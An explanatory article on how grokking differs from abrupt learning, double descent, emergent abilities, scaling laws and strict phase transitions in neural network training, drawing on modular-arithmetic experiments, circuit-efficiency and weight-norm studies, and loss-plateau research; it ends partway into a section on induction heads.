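# How to tell grokking from phase transitions, emergent abilities, double descent and power-law scaling in neural network training

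## What do grokking, phase transition, emergence and power-law scaling each mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Performance usually improves gradually as training continues or as networks get larger, but sometimes it jumps. Researchers have several names for these jumps (grokking, phase transition, emergence, double descent) and contrast them with power-law scaling, which is smooth and predictable improvement with size. The names overlap in everyday use, but they refer to different measurements on different axes.

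### Training, testing and the recurring example

The training set contains the examples the network learns from. The test set, which some papers call a validation set, contains examples kept out of training to test whether the network generalises. At each training step, a program computes the network's error on a batch of training examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. A run may take thousands or millions of steps.

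Researchers track accuracy, the share of answers that are right, and loss, a penalty that depends on how much probability the network gave to the right answer. The usual choice of loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability. Loss can fall while accuracy stays the same. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, describes a hypothetical network whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example. If some wrong answer is still slightly more probable each time, accuracy stays at zero, while cross-entropy falls from about 4.6 to 0.8.

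Much of the research on grokking uses one small task, modular addition, written a + b mod p. The network receives two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Clocks add hours in the same way, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. There are p² possible pairs, and the experimenter trains the network on some of them and tests it on the rest. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, set p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained on 30% of them. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information that 5 comes after 4. With 113 possible answers, a random guess is right less than 1% of the time.

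The task is useful because a network can fit the training pairs in two different ways, and anyone can check which one it found. For example, with p = 5, as in Zhao, the three training examples could be 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table of these answers and the rule of addition modulo 5 both have zero training loss, but only the rule gives the answer to 2 + 4, which is 1. Memorisation means fitting the training examples in a way that does not carry over to unseen ones, and training loss alone cannot distinguish it from learning the rule.

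Memorisation requires a fixed dataset that the network sees repeatedly. In fresh-data training, also called online training, every batch is newly sampled, so examples don't repeat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, train this way on a task related to modular addition. The network receives 16 numbers and must output the sum of each neighbouring pair mod 17, with 256 new sequences at every step. There are 16¹⁶ possible sequences, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so repeats practically never occur, and training loss and test loss are essentially the same. The table of single sums is far too small for this. At 256 pairs a step, training on Nanda and colleagues' table would draw as many pairs as the table contains within 50 steps, and soon no unseen pairs would be left for testing.

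### Learning curves and scaling curves

A learning curve plots performance against training steps within one run. A scaling curve plots performance against model size, amount of data or computation across many runs, so each point is a separate network, usually measured at the end of its training. Both can show a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. In a learning curve, the rise means that one network improved during training, while in a scaling curve it means that a larger network reached a level of performance that a smaller one did not. The scaling curve doesn't show when during training the larger network reached that level.

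A power law is a smooth relation y = c·x^(−α), where c and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss of a family of networks follows y = 16·x^(−0.1), where x is the number of weights. A network with a million weights then has a loss of 4.0, one with ten million 3.2, one with a hundred million 2.5 and one with a billion 2.0. Every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by the same factor, 0.79. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall on a straight line with slope −0.1, which researchers can extend to estimate the loss of a network that nobody has built.

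*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) quotes the 2020 finding by Kaplan and colleagues that language model performance has a power-law relationship with each of model size, dataset size and computation, as long as the other two are not bottlenecks. The trends span more than six orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues added that the trends must flatten before loss reaches zero.

### The six terms

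Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted a fixed training set. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*, where they trained a small network on half the entries in the table for division mod 97. Its training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000, but its accuracy on the held-out entries took nearly a million steps to reach that level.

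In abrupt learning, the training loss plateaus and then drops sharply, and training and test performance change together. For example, when Gopalani and Hu's network is trained on the neighbouring-sums task, its loss stays high for many steps and then falls quickly to its lowest value.

Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as model size or training time grows. When model size varies, the peak typically lies near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit all its training data.

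An ability is emergent if smaller models perform near chance on it and larger models clearly have it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3 language models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. On a test of short sums and products, every model with fewer than 13 billion parameters (weights) scored close to zero, while the model with 13 billion scored well above chance.

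A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that relates loss to model size, data or compute. Researchers use it to predict the loss of large training runs from the results of small ones.

In the strict physics sense, a phase transition is a change that becomes a singularity, such as a jump or a divergence, as the size of the system goes to infinity. A steep change that stays smooth however large the system becomes is a crossover. The two can look much the same in a single finite system.

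### How the labels came to be mixed

Some of the confusion comes from how Wei and colleagues define emergence. Drawing on "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, they describe emergence in general as a qualitative change in behaviour that results from quantitative changes in a system, without specifying which quantity changes. They then narrow the idea to model scale, but add that the jump is "also known as a *phase transition*", by which they mean a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. This sense of the term depends on surprise and involves no limit of infinite size, so a crossover could satisfy it.

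A year later, Nanda and colleagues used the broad definition of emergence. Their paper on grokking opens with new capabilities that arise from scaling up parameters, training data or training steps. Because that list includes training steps, grokking counts as emergence even though it happens in a single network of fixed size. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) apply both "emergent" and "phase transition" to grokking in their title, *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*. Within a few sentences, their introduction moves from grokking to the dispute over whether the abilities described by Wei and colleagues are real. Yet their experiments use only one modulus, 97, and one network width, 250 hidden neurons, so they could not show what happens as a system grows.

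The other terms overlap too. Gopalani and Hu say in their discussion of related work that grokking belongs to fixed datasets and abrupt learning to fresh data, but in their introduction they describe the plateau as a case of emergence and refer to "sharp phase transitions". A summary table in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes emergent abilities to a phase transition that occurs when pre-training loss crosses a critical threshold. In the division run that gave grokking its name, Power and colleagues also called the held-out loss curve a double descent, because the loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell again. Havlík lists more names for sudden improvement, including "breakthroughs", "breaks" and "phase change", and notes that the recent literature often uses them interchangeably.

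In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that grokking is now routinely described as a phase transition. They object to declaring a transition because an S-shaped curve fits a single training run, and point out that physicists who study phase transitions would consider such a fit far from sufficient. Zhao similarly argues that not every late improvement in a held-out curve should be called grokking. If test performance rises gradually together with training performance, the run may be interesting, but he would not call it grokking.

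An experiment can be sound even if its label is loose. Nanda and colleagues speak of phase transitions in their introduction, then conclude that grokking in their networks comes from the gradual strengthening of structure in the weights, followed by the removal of what the network had memorised. The measurement is good, but "phase transition" is an awkward term for a gradual process. Loose labels cause problems when a reader applies a conclusion about one phenomenon to another because the two share a name.

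### What each label predicts

When a network performs badly on held-out data, a researcher can train it longer, add data, build a larger network or change the metric. The labels imply different predictions about how each of these changes should affect the results.

Grokking suggests longer training as a remedy for poor generalisation. Anyone who stopped the division run at step 10,000 would have seen near-perfect training accuracy and almost no generalisation, and could reasonably have concluded that the network would not generalise. Longer training can also end a plateau in abrupt learning, but the training loss distinguishes the two cases, since it is already near zero in grokking and still high on the plateau. In double descent, extra training can increase the test error before reducing it. Under a scaling law for training time, longer training brings only a modest gain, whose size can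 be calculated beforehand.

Adding training data markedly shortens the grokking delay, the number of steps between fitting the training set and performing well on held-out data. (Zhao defines the delay as the ratio of the two times, which is roughly 1,000 in the division run.) On another of their tasks, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held about 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy tended to rise together, and the delay mostly disappeared. This prediction doesn't apply to training on fresh data, where there is no fixed set to enlarge.

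If the ability is emergent in the sense of Wei and colleagues, a larger model is worth trying. They give the example of GPT-3, which performed no better than chance, even at its largest size, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, but Google's PaLM, with a broadly similar design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance, so greater size was enough for that test. For a larger model, a scaling law predicts a fixed proportional drop in loss, while under double descent the test error can rise as the model approaches the interpolation threshold. In a strict phase transition, the change should become ever sharper as the system grows, but the system need not be the network. Bi and colleagues keep the network fixed and enlarge p, the modulus of the addition task.

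Changing the metric also affects the cases differently. Wei and colleagues re-examined six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, and found that cross-entropy improved even among small models whose accuracy was still close to chance, so some of the suddenness came from the scoring. Switching from accuracy to loss reveals no such early improvement in the division run, where the held-out loss kept getting worse until about step 100,000, long after the network had fitted its training set. The switch also doesn't remove the plateau in abrupt learning, because that plateau is in the loss itself.

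Two facts about a graph already settle a good deal: what is on its horizontal axis, and what the training loss does.

| Phenomenon | Horizontal axis | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking | Training steps, one run on a fixed dataset | Falls close to zero early, long before test performance improves |
| Abrupt learning | Training steps, one run, typically on fresh data | Stays on a plateau, then drops sharply together with test loss |
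| Double descent | Model size across runs, or training steps in one run | Generally keeps falling while test error rises and falls again |
| Emergent ability | Model size or training compute, many runs | Usually falls smoothly from one model to the next |
| Scaling law | Model size, data or compute, many runs | Falls smoothly, usually as a power law |
| Phase transition (strict sense) | A control parameter, such as the fraction of data used for training, at several system sizes | No fixed pattern; the definition concerns the limit of infinite size |

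## What is grokking, and what causes the delay?

A network that groks generalises long after it has fitted its training set. In the division run, generalising took about a thousand times as many steps as fitting. Training accuracy is already nearly at its maximum during the delay, so something else that is still changing must explain it.

### The original experiments

Power and colleagues worked with tables of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ stands for an operation such as addition, division or the composition of two permutations. They trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. The table for division mod 97 has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and half of them formed the training set. Held-out accuracy barely changed before step 100,000. To show how late generalisation can begin, they allowed this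 run up to a million steps and did not use weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's weights during training. Most of their other runs used weight decay and ended at 100,000 steps.

On the table for composing permutations of five objects, training on fewer entries delayed generalisation, but the time to reach 99% training accuracy stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to the training recipe. For some operations, the network never generalised within the training time allowed. On x³ + xy² + y mod 97, it memorised its training entries but failed to generalise even with 95% of the table.

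### Which runs count as grokking

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) defines the grokking delay as the number of training steps between the memorisation time and the grokking time. The memorisation time is the first step with training accuracy of at least 0.99, and the grokking time is the first step with test accuracy of at least 0.9. These cut-offs are conventions, but the choice matters little when accuracy rises steeply. Moving the test threshold to 0.8 or 0.95 changed the measured overall size of the network's weights at grokking by less than 2%.

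To measure accuracy when a network predicts a continuous quantity, the experimenter has to decide how close counts as correct. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) warn in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that this choice can make accuracy curves misleading. They track loss instead, as do Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) in *To Grok Grokking*. Xu and colleagues measure the delay from the last step where the training loss exceeds a small value ε to the first step where the test loss is below a chosen level c.

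Power and colleagues describe grokking more loosely, as a sudden rise in held-out accuracy long after the network has severely overfitted its training set. A near-perfect fit to the training data is essential, because a network that is still learning its training set can improve on held-out data for ordinary reasons. A gap is also essential, but no natural cut-off separates a short delay from grokking. Giving the number of steps, or the ratio of the two times, is more informative than arguing over the label.

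Grokking does not have to be abrupt. Most published plots of it have a logarithmic step axis, which makes late changes look sudden. In the division run, held-out accuracy rose somewhere between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000. That interval is nine-tenths of the run, but on a logarithmic axis it is the same width as the interval between steps 100 and 1,000.

### The algorithm in a grokked network

Nanda and colleagues recovered the algorithm for addition mod 113 from the weights of a one-layer transformer that had grokked. The network treats numbers as angles. For some whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network converts the input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the input b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), so that each number becomes a point on a circle. It then combines the two points with the angle-addition identities:

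cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Turning by the angle for a and then by the angle for b gives the angle for a + b. Adding or subtracting 113 changes the angle by a whole number of turns, so a + b and its remainder after division by 113 are at the same point on the circle.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score, which researchers call a logit, based on a third identity:

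cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113. For 60 + 70 = 130, the candidate c = 17 gives 130 − 17 = 113, so 17 has the highest score. This is the right answer, since 130 divided by 113 leaves a remainder of 17.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one, which scores 1. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two cosines puts its total far below the right answer's. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and its score for each c was close to a weighted sum of the five cosines, which accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores.

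They also tested whether the network depended on these frequencies. When they deleted all the other frequencies from the output scores, the loss fell by 70%, so those frequencies had been slightly harmful noise. When they instead removed the key frequencies from the signals that feed the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four more networks with different random starting weights used other frequencies but the same algorithm.

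### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for traces of it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, internal quantities that change gradually while the visible metric stays flat. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the output scores, and it shows how well the unfinished algorithm would do by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training set when the key frequencies are deleted. Deleting them does little damage if the network has only memorised, because a lookup table spreads over all frequencies, but makes training performance much worse if the network relies on the algorithm.

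The measures divide the run into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which in this experiment takes one training step.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat and low | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
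| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was replacing one way of answering the training questions with another, but neither training loss nor test loss revealed the change. The clearest evidence is the rise in excluded loss, which shows that by the end of circuit formation the network depended on the key frequencies even for examples it had memorised long before. Test loss stayed high because the memorised component was still pushing the scores toward wrong answers. Test loss fell once weight decay had removed that component.

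*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to saved earlier versions of the network. This limits the measures' practical use, and Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Their measures describe the algorithm replacing memorisation, but they don't explain why this happens or why it takes so long.

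### A case simple enough to calculate

Xu and colleagues prove that a delay can arise in ridge regression, a linear model with weight decay. They show that the model fits the training data early, still generalises poorly long afterwards, and eventually reaches an arbitrarily small test error. According to their survey of the theory, earlier work had proved only parts of this sequence.

The model converts an input x into a list of m fixed features, φ(x), multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With the weights written as a vector θ, the prediction is θ·φ(x). Given n training examples with targets yᵢ, a step size η and weight decay λ, each step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

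θ(t+1) = θ(t) − (η/n) Σᵢ (θ(t)·φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ) φ(xᵢ) − ηλθ(t)

The middle term reduces the training error, and the last term shrinks all the weights.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has 10,000 weights and 100 training examples. The 100 feature vectors span at most 100 directions in a space of 10,000. Split θ into a part u that lies within those directions and a part v at right angles to all of them. Since v·φ(xᵢ) = 0 for every training example, v has no effect on the training error. The middle term is a sum of multiples of the φ(xᵢ), so it has no effect on v either. Only weight decay changes v:

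v(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)v(t)

A new example usually points partly along v, so v's random initial values continue to cause errors on new data. In the simplest case that Xu and colleagues treat, the correct output is always zero, so anything left in θ is error. Then u shrinks at a rate that depends mostly on the data, while v shrinks at rate λ.

If the data rate is 1 and λ is 0.001, with time measured as steps multiplied by η, then u falls to a hundredth of its initial size after ln(100)/1 ≈ 4.6 units. The same reduction in v takes ln(100)/0.001 ≈ 4,600 units. The model therefore fits its training set in about 5 units and generalises after several thousand. Reducing λ to 0.0001 would increase the wait to about 46,000 units without slowing the fit. With no weight decay, v would never shrink.

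In this model, the part of the squared test error that comes from v decays steadily. It is at 82% of its initial value after 100 units of time, 14% after 1,000 and 0.01% after 4,600. On a logarithmic time axis, this decay looks like a long plateau followed by a drop.

The calculation shows that a long delay doesn't require many layers or any change in a model's features. But it can't fully explain grokking in modular addition, because there the network has to build its cosines and sines before it can use them. The division run is also hard to explain this way, because it generalised with no weight decay.

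### Competition between circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes grokking as a competition between two mechanisms, called circuits, inside one network. One circuit memorises and the other generalises. Both can give the right answers on the training set, and the network's output is a mixture of the two circuits' outputs.

After training accuracy reaches 100%, cross-entropy continues to fall as the right answer's score pulls further ahead of the others. Higher scores require larger weights, but weight decay penalises a large weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it can produce a high score with a small norm. If the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, training can lower the total penalty by strengthening the generalising circuit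 and weakening the other. If the generalising circuit also develops more slowly, the network memorises first and generalises later.

Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation where training adjusted the strengths of two ready-made lookup tables, one that memorised and one that generalised. When the generalising table was efficient but slow to strengthen, the test loss fell late. When it was less efficient than the memorising table, the test loss never fell. When both tables strengthened equally fast, the test loss fell together with the training loss. Because these ingredients were built into the simulation, it shows only that they are sufficient to produce the delay, and Varma and colleagues claim no more than that.

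The more informative tests vary the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store something for every additional example, so its efficiency should fall as the training set grows. A circuit that implements the rule already covers new examples, so its efficiency should stay the same. At some critical data size, the two should be equally efficient. To measure memorisation alone, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which contain no rule to find. These networks needed a larger norm to reach a given score as the training set grew. Networks that had learned modular addition did not, although results varied considerably between random starts.

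A critical size implies that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained a network on the complete addition table until it answered every pair correctly, then continued training it on a small part of the same table. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the omitted pairs collapsed to near zero, which they call ungrokking. The network had already seen the remaining examples and answered them correctly, so new information can't have caused the collapse. As they had predicted, the strength of weight decay barely affected the size at which the collapse occurred. They found the same pattern on several other tasks.

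Varma and colleagues also looked for semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy, in training sets slightly larger than their estimate of the critical size. Of 200 runs trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, at least six ended that way, including one at 83%. This supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't strictly require it. They also suspect that many of the partial results would have become complete with more training.

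One of Nanda and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with Varma and colleagues' account. With the smaller modulus 53 and 30% of the pairs, their networks never generalised at the standard weight decay but did when it was five times as strong. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a network can memorise a small table with such small weights that only a strong penalty favours the rule. On Varma and colleagues' account, the strength of weight decay should affect how fast a network switches to the better circuit, but not which circuit it ends up with. The runs at standard weight decay would then have been too short, and only longer runs could test that explanation.

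The largest gap in this account, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that it depends on weight decay, yet some networks grok without it, though usually more slowly. They speculate that gradient descent itself slightly favours efficient solutions, adding to the effect of weight decay when it is used. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking in their own networks only with some form of regularisation, meaning training rules that discourage complicated solutions. Their networks also grokked when they replaced weight decay with moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. For runs like the division run, they suspect that instabilities in the optimiser, the procedure that computes the weight updates, act as a hidden regulariser.

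Varma and colleagues also leave open why the generalising circuit develops slowly in the first place.

### From lazy to rich training

Kumar and colleagues offer an answer to that question. Close to its starting weights w₀, a network's output changes almost linearly with the weights:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

In lazy training, this approximation holds throughout, so the network behaves like the linear model in the ridge example, with the gradients at w₀ as its fixed features. In rich training, the weights move far enough for the features to change. Kumar and colleagues propose that what looks like memorisation is lazy training, in which the network fits its examples with the random features it started with. In their account, it generalises later, once it has developed better features.

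They demonstrate this with a target function, y = ½(β·x)², that depends on only one direction β in the input. If x has D dimensions, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise, while a network that learns features needs only a number proportional to D. For D = 100, ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 examples compared with about 100. A training set between the two sizes can produce grokking, because the network can fit it early with poor features and generalise later with good ones. With much more data, training and test loss fall together, and with much less, the network never generalises.

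The theory also suggests that scaling the network's output can control the delay. Multiplying the output by a large factor lets tiny weight changes fit the data, so the features barely move and training stays lazy for longer. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a larger factor lengthened the delay and a small one removed it. Adjusting the factor also made grokking disappear gradually in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear models of training, lists other changes with the same effect, including smaller starting weights and larger target values. It concludes that grokking happens when a network starts out badly scaled, and that starting in the rich regime avoids the delay.

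Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm was rising. Grokking therefore doesn't require a steady fall in the weight norm.

Their account also has gaps. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes that without weight decay the change from lazy to rich training tends to come much later and be less sharp, so the two explanations may describe the same process, with weight decay ending the lazy phase. Ungrokking is harder to explain by feature learning alone. If a network has already learned good features and still answers every remaining example correctly, it isn't obvious why further training would change those features unless something like weight decay favors another solution. And the ridge model shows a delay although its features never change, so a move from lazy to rich training can't be the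 only cause of grokking.

### The dispute over weight norm

A simpler hypothesis is that the weight norm determines when a network generalises. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) fixed the norm at a series of values, minimised the training loss at each, and plotted training and test loss against the norm. The training loss curve is L-shaped, high for small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss curve is U-shaped, with its minimum near a norm they call w_c. A network that starts with a norm w₀ well above w_c quickly fits the training set, but its test loss is high. Weight decay of strength γ then shrinks the norm as w₀e^(−γt), so it reaches w_c after a time of about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ. If w₀ is twice w_c, this takes about 23 units of time for γ = 0.03 and 0.7 for γ = 1.

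They tested the formula on a small network that learned to imitate another of the same design. When its starting weights were twice the standard size, weight decay had no effect on the time to 95% training accuracy, but the time to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to weight decay. Oversized starting weights also produced delays with film reviews, molecules and handwritten digits, though the handwritten digits case is disputed. With 1,000 film reviews and starting weights six times the standard size, the network fitted its training set within 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000, though less sharply than in the arithmetic tasks. Keeping the weight norm small almost eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task.

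The molecule network grokked with zero weight decay, for which the formula gives an infinite delay, so Liu and colleagues infer that something else had a regularising effect. Kumar and colleagues' runs with a rising norm are a more direct objection. They argue that oversized starting weights cause delays by making training lazy, and that enlarging the network's output does the same without changing the weights. Truong and colleagues review further objections. Minegishi and colleagues found sparse subnetworks that generalise faster than a full network of equal norm. Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights, often while the norm grew. Lyle and colleagues, in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), accept that the norm and grokking are correlated but consider it unclear how they are causally related.

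Truong and colleagues tried to settle the question by controlling the norm directly. They trained a two-layer network on addition mod 59, using 40% of the pairs. In ordinary runs, the network grokked when its norm had fallen to about 54.6, and this value varied by only 1–2% across different amounts of data. They then repeated the runs, but after the network had memorised its training set, they rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of the usual value. They later did the same with a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal signals.

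| Held norm ρ, relative to the usual value | Median steps to grok, two-layer network | Median steps to grok, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so the usual value is not a threshold they have to cross. However, they took longer at higher norms. In the two-layer network, the time grew roughly as e^(7.5ρ), so each extra 15% in the norm multiplied it by about three. The exponent was nearly the same for four different moduli. In the transformer, each extra 15% multiplied the time by about ten.

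At ρ = 1.30, no run grokked before step 20,000, but most had by step 30,000. Truong and colleagues had earlier used a budget of 20,000 steps and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking, when the high norm only delays it. The same mistake is possible in any experiment that reports a failure to grok.

In one control, rescaling the norm once and then letting it move freely left the grokking time within about 15% of normal. For norms below the usual value, the speed-up was indistinguishable from that of stronger weight decay, so only the delay at high norms is evidence that the norm has a separate effect.

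These findings come from one group's preprint. The exponential holds over a narrow range, and above ρ = 1.25 the delay grew more slowly than the formula predicts. The law also fails in some settings. In a transformer with layer normalisation, fixing the norm of any one group of weights had only a weak effect, because the normalisation cancels most changes in the size of the weights. On a second task, which asks whether a few hidden positions in a string of bits contain an odd or even number of ones, weight decay could reproduce the delay at high norms.

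Within those limits, the experiment partly supports both sides. Grokking occurred at a constant norm, which confirms Kumar and colleagues' argument that the norm need not fall. Its timing changed greatly, which confirms Liu and colleagues' view that the norm matters. The result is also consistent with large weights keeping a network closer to lazy training, but Truong and colleagues did not test that. They saw the sines and cosines form as the norm declined but did not intervene on either, so their evidence is about when the network generalises and doesn't settle how the norm affects the way the network builds the algorithm.

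### Three common ingredients

These accounts differ over what changes slowly, but they all require a finite training set that the network sees repeatedly. Nanda and colleagues tested this by training a network to add five-digit numbers. When the network received newly sampled numbers at every step, training and test loss coincided and it did not grok. It did grok when they restricted it to 700 examples. Two other tasks gave the same result with 512 examples each.

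There must also be more than one way to fit that training set, and the less general way must be easier for training to find. The amount of data largely determines whether this holds. On addition mod 113, Nanda and colleagues saw grokking when they trained on 30–50% of the pairs and immediate generalisation with 60% or more. With 10% or 20%, the networks had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Other kinds of model can also meet this condition. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. The paper also describes inducing grokking by adding input dimensions that contained only spurious information, which gives a model extra ways to fit the training examples without learning the rule.

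Grokking also requires a slow pressure towards the general solution that persists after the training error has become small. In ridge regression, this pressure comes entirely from weight decay. In neural networks, much of it usually comes from weight decay, but the gradual change of features during ordinary gradient descent can replace weight decay. Without any such pressure, the network stays with its first solution, and if the pressure is strong enough, the delay shrinks or disappears.

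No network account yet predicts the length of the delay from first principles. Varma and colleagues note that the time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks, and they say their theory does not explain why.

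## How does grokking differ from a plateau in training loss that ends in a sudden drop?

A test curve that stays flat for a long time and then improves sharply could come from either grokking or abrupt learning. They differ in the training loss during the flat stretch, which is already low in grokking but still stuck at a high value in abrupt learning.

Grokking and a training-loss plateau that ends in a sudden drop are still closely related. On several tasks, experimenters have turned one into the other just by changing the amount of training data. Some researchers have therefore proposed that grokking is abrupt learning preceded by a period of memorisation. This description fits small transformers well, but not linear models.

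### What happens during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu examined the inside of a network during a loss plateau. In their neighbouring-sums task, the first answer is a copy of the first input, and each later answer is the sum of two neighbouring inputs. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the component that brings information from earlier positions in a sequence to the current one. To produce the fifth answer, the head should draw on the fourth and fifth inputs and ignore the rest. Every sequence was new and training used no weight decay, so neither memorisation nor weight decay can explain the plateau.

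During the plateau, the network gave the first answer correctly and mostly failed on the others. This partial solution differs from memorisation because it works just as well on new sequences. The network also repeated itself, and within about 50 steps, about 80% of its answers were the same as the next answer in the sequence. Its internal vectors at different answer positions, excluding the first, became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Neither pattern was present before training.

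The repetition doesn't seem to be copied from the data. Gopalani and Hu also trained on running totals, choosing the inputs so that two consecutive answers were never equal. The network still used only a few distinct symbols early in training, and the cosine similarity still reached 0.8. When the correct output was the first input repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Repetition is easy for a transformer to learn, which is probably why it appears first.

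Gopalani and Hu measured the share of total attention that fell on the correct input positions. The share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, with a noticeable increase between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. This share is a progress measure for abrupt learning, much as restricted loss is for grokking.

To test whether attention caused the plateau, the researchers changed it during training. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start made the network learn faster, and the cosine similarity peaked at only about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer. They also took the attention weights and symbol encodings from a trained network, froze them and trained the remaining layers from scratch, which removed the plateau. Freezing the trained symbol encodings without the attention weights did not remove it, and neither did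 freezing the trained layer that follows attention.

These interventions are good evidence that slow learning of attention causes the plateau on this task, though Gopalani and Hu don't know why attention is slow to learn. They found similar symptoms in real language models. In four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average cosine similarity started at 0.4–0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. But they didn't intervene on attention in these larger models, so the causal evidence comes from the small networks.

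### Hidden bits and repeated text

An earlier and harder example is sparse parity, the odd-or-even task with hidden bits that Truong and colleagues also used. With 50 bits and three hidden positions, there are 19,600 possible triples. Even a rule that uses two of the correct positions and one wrong one is right exactly half the time, which is no better than chance.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task with fresh random strings. In almost all of them, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell rapidly. Training seems to make gradual progress during the plateau rather than search at random for the right positions. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but in a million trials none finished much sooner than the median. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's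 starting weights and much less on which examples it received. And while the loss was flat, the largest change in any single weight since the start of training kept growing, which a random search would not explain.

Two of the architectures tested had no plateau. Both were wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the power k, where k is the number of hidden positions, and their error fell roughly in a straight line from the start. So whether a plateau appears depends on the network as well as the task.

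A third example comes from language models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated text. If "Marie Curie" appears in a document and "Marie" appears again later, an induction head makes "Curie" a more likely next word. This takes two heads in different layers. The first records at each position which token (a word or part of a word) came before it. The second uses these records to find the token that followed "Marie" last time and copies it.

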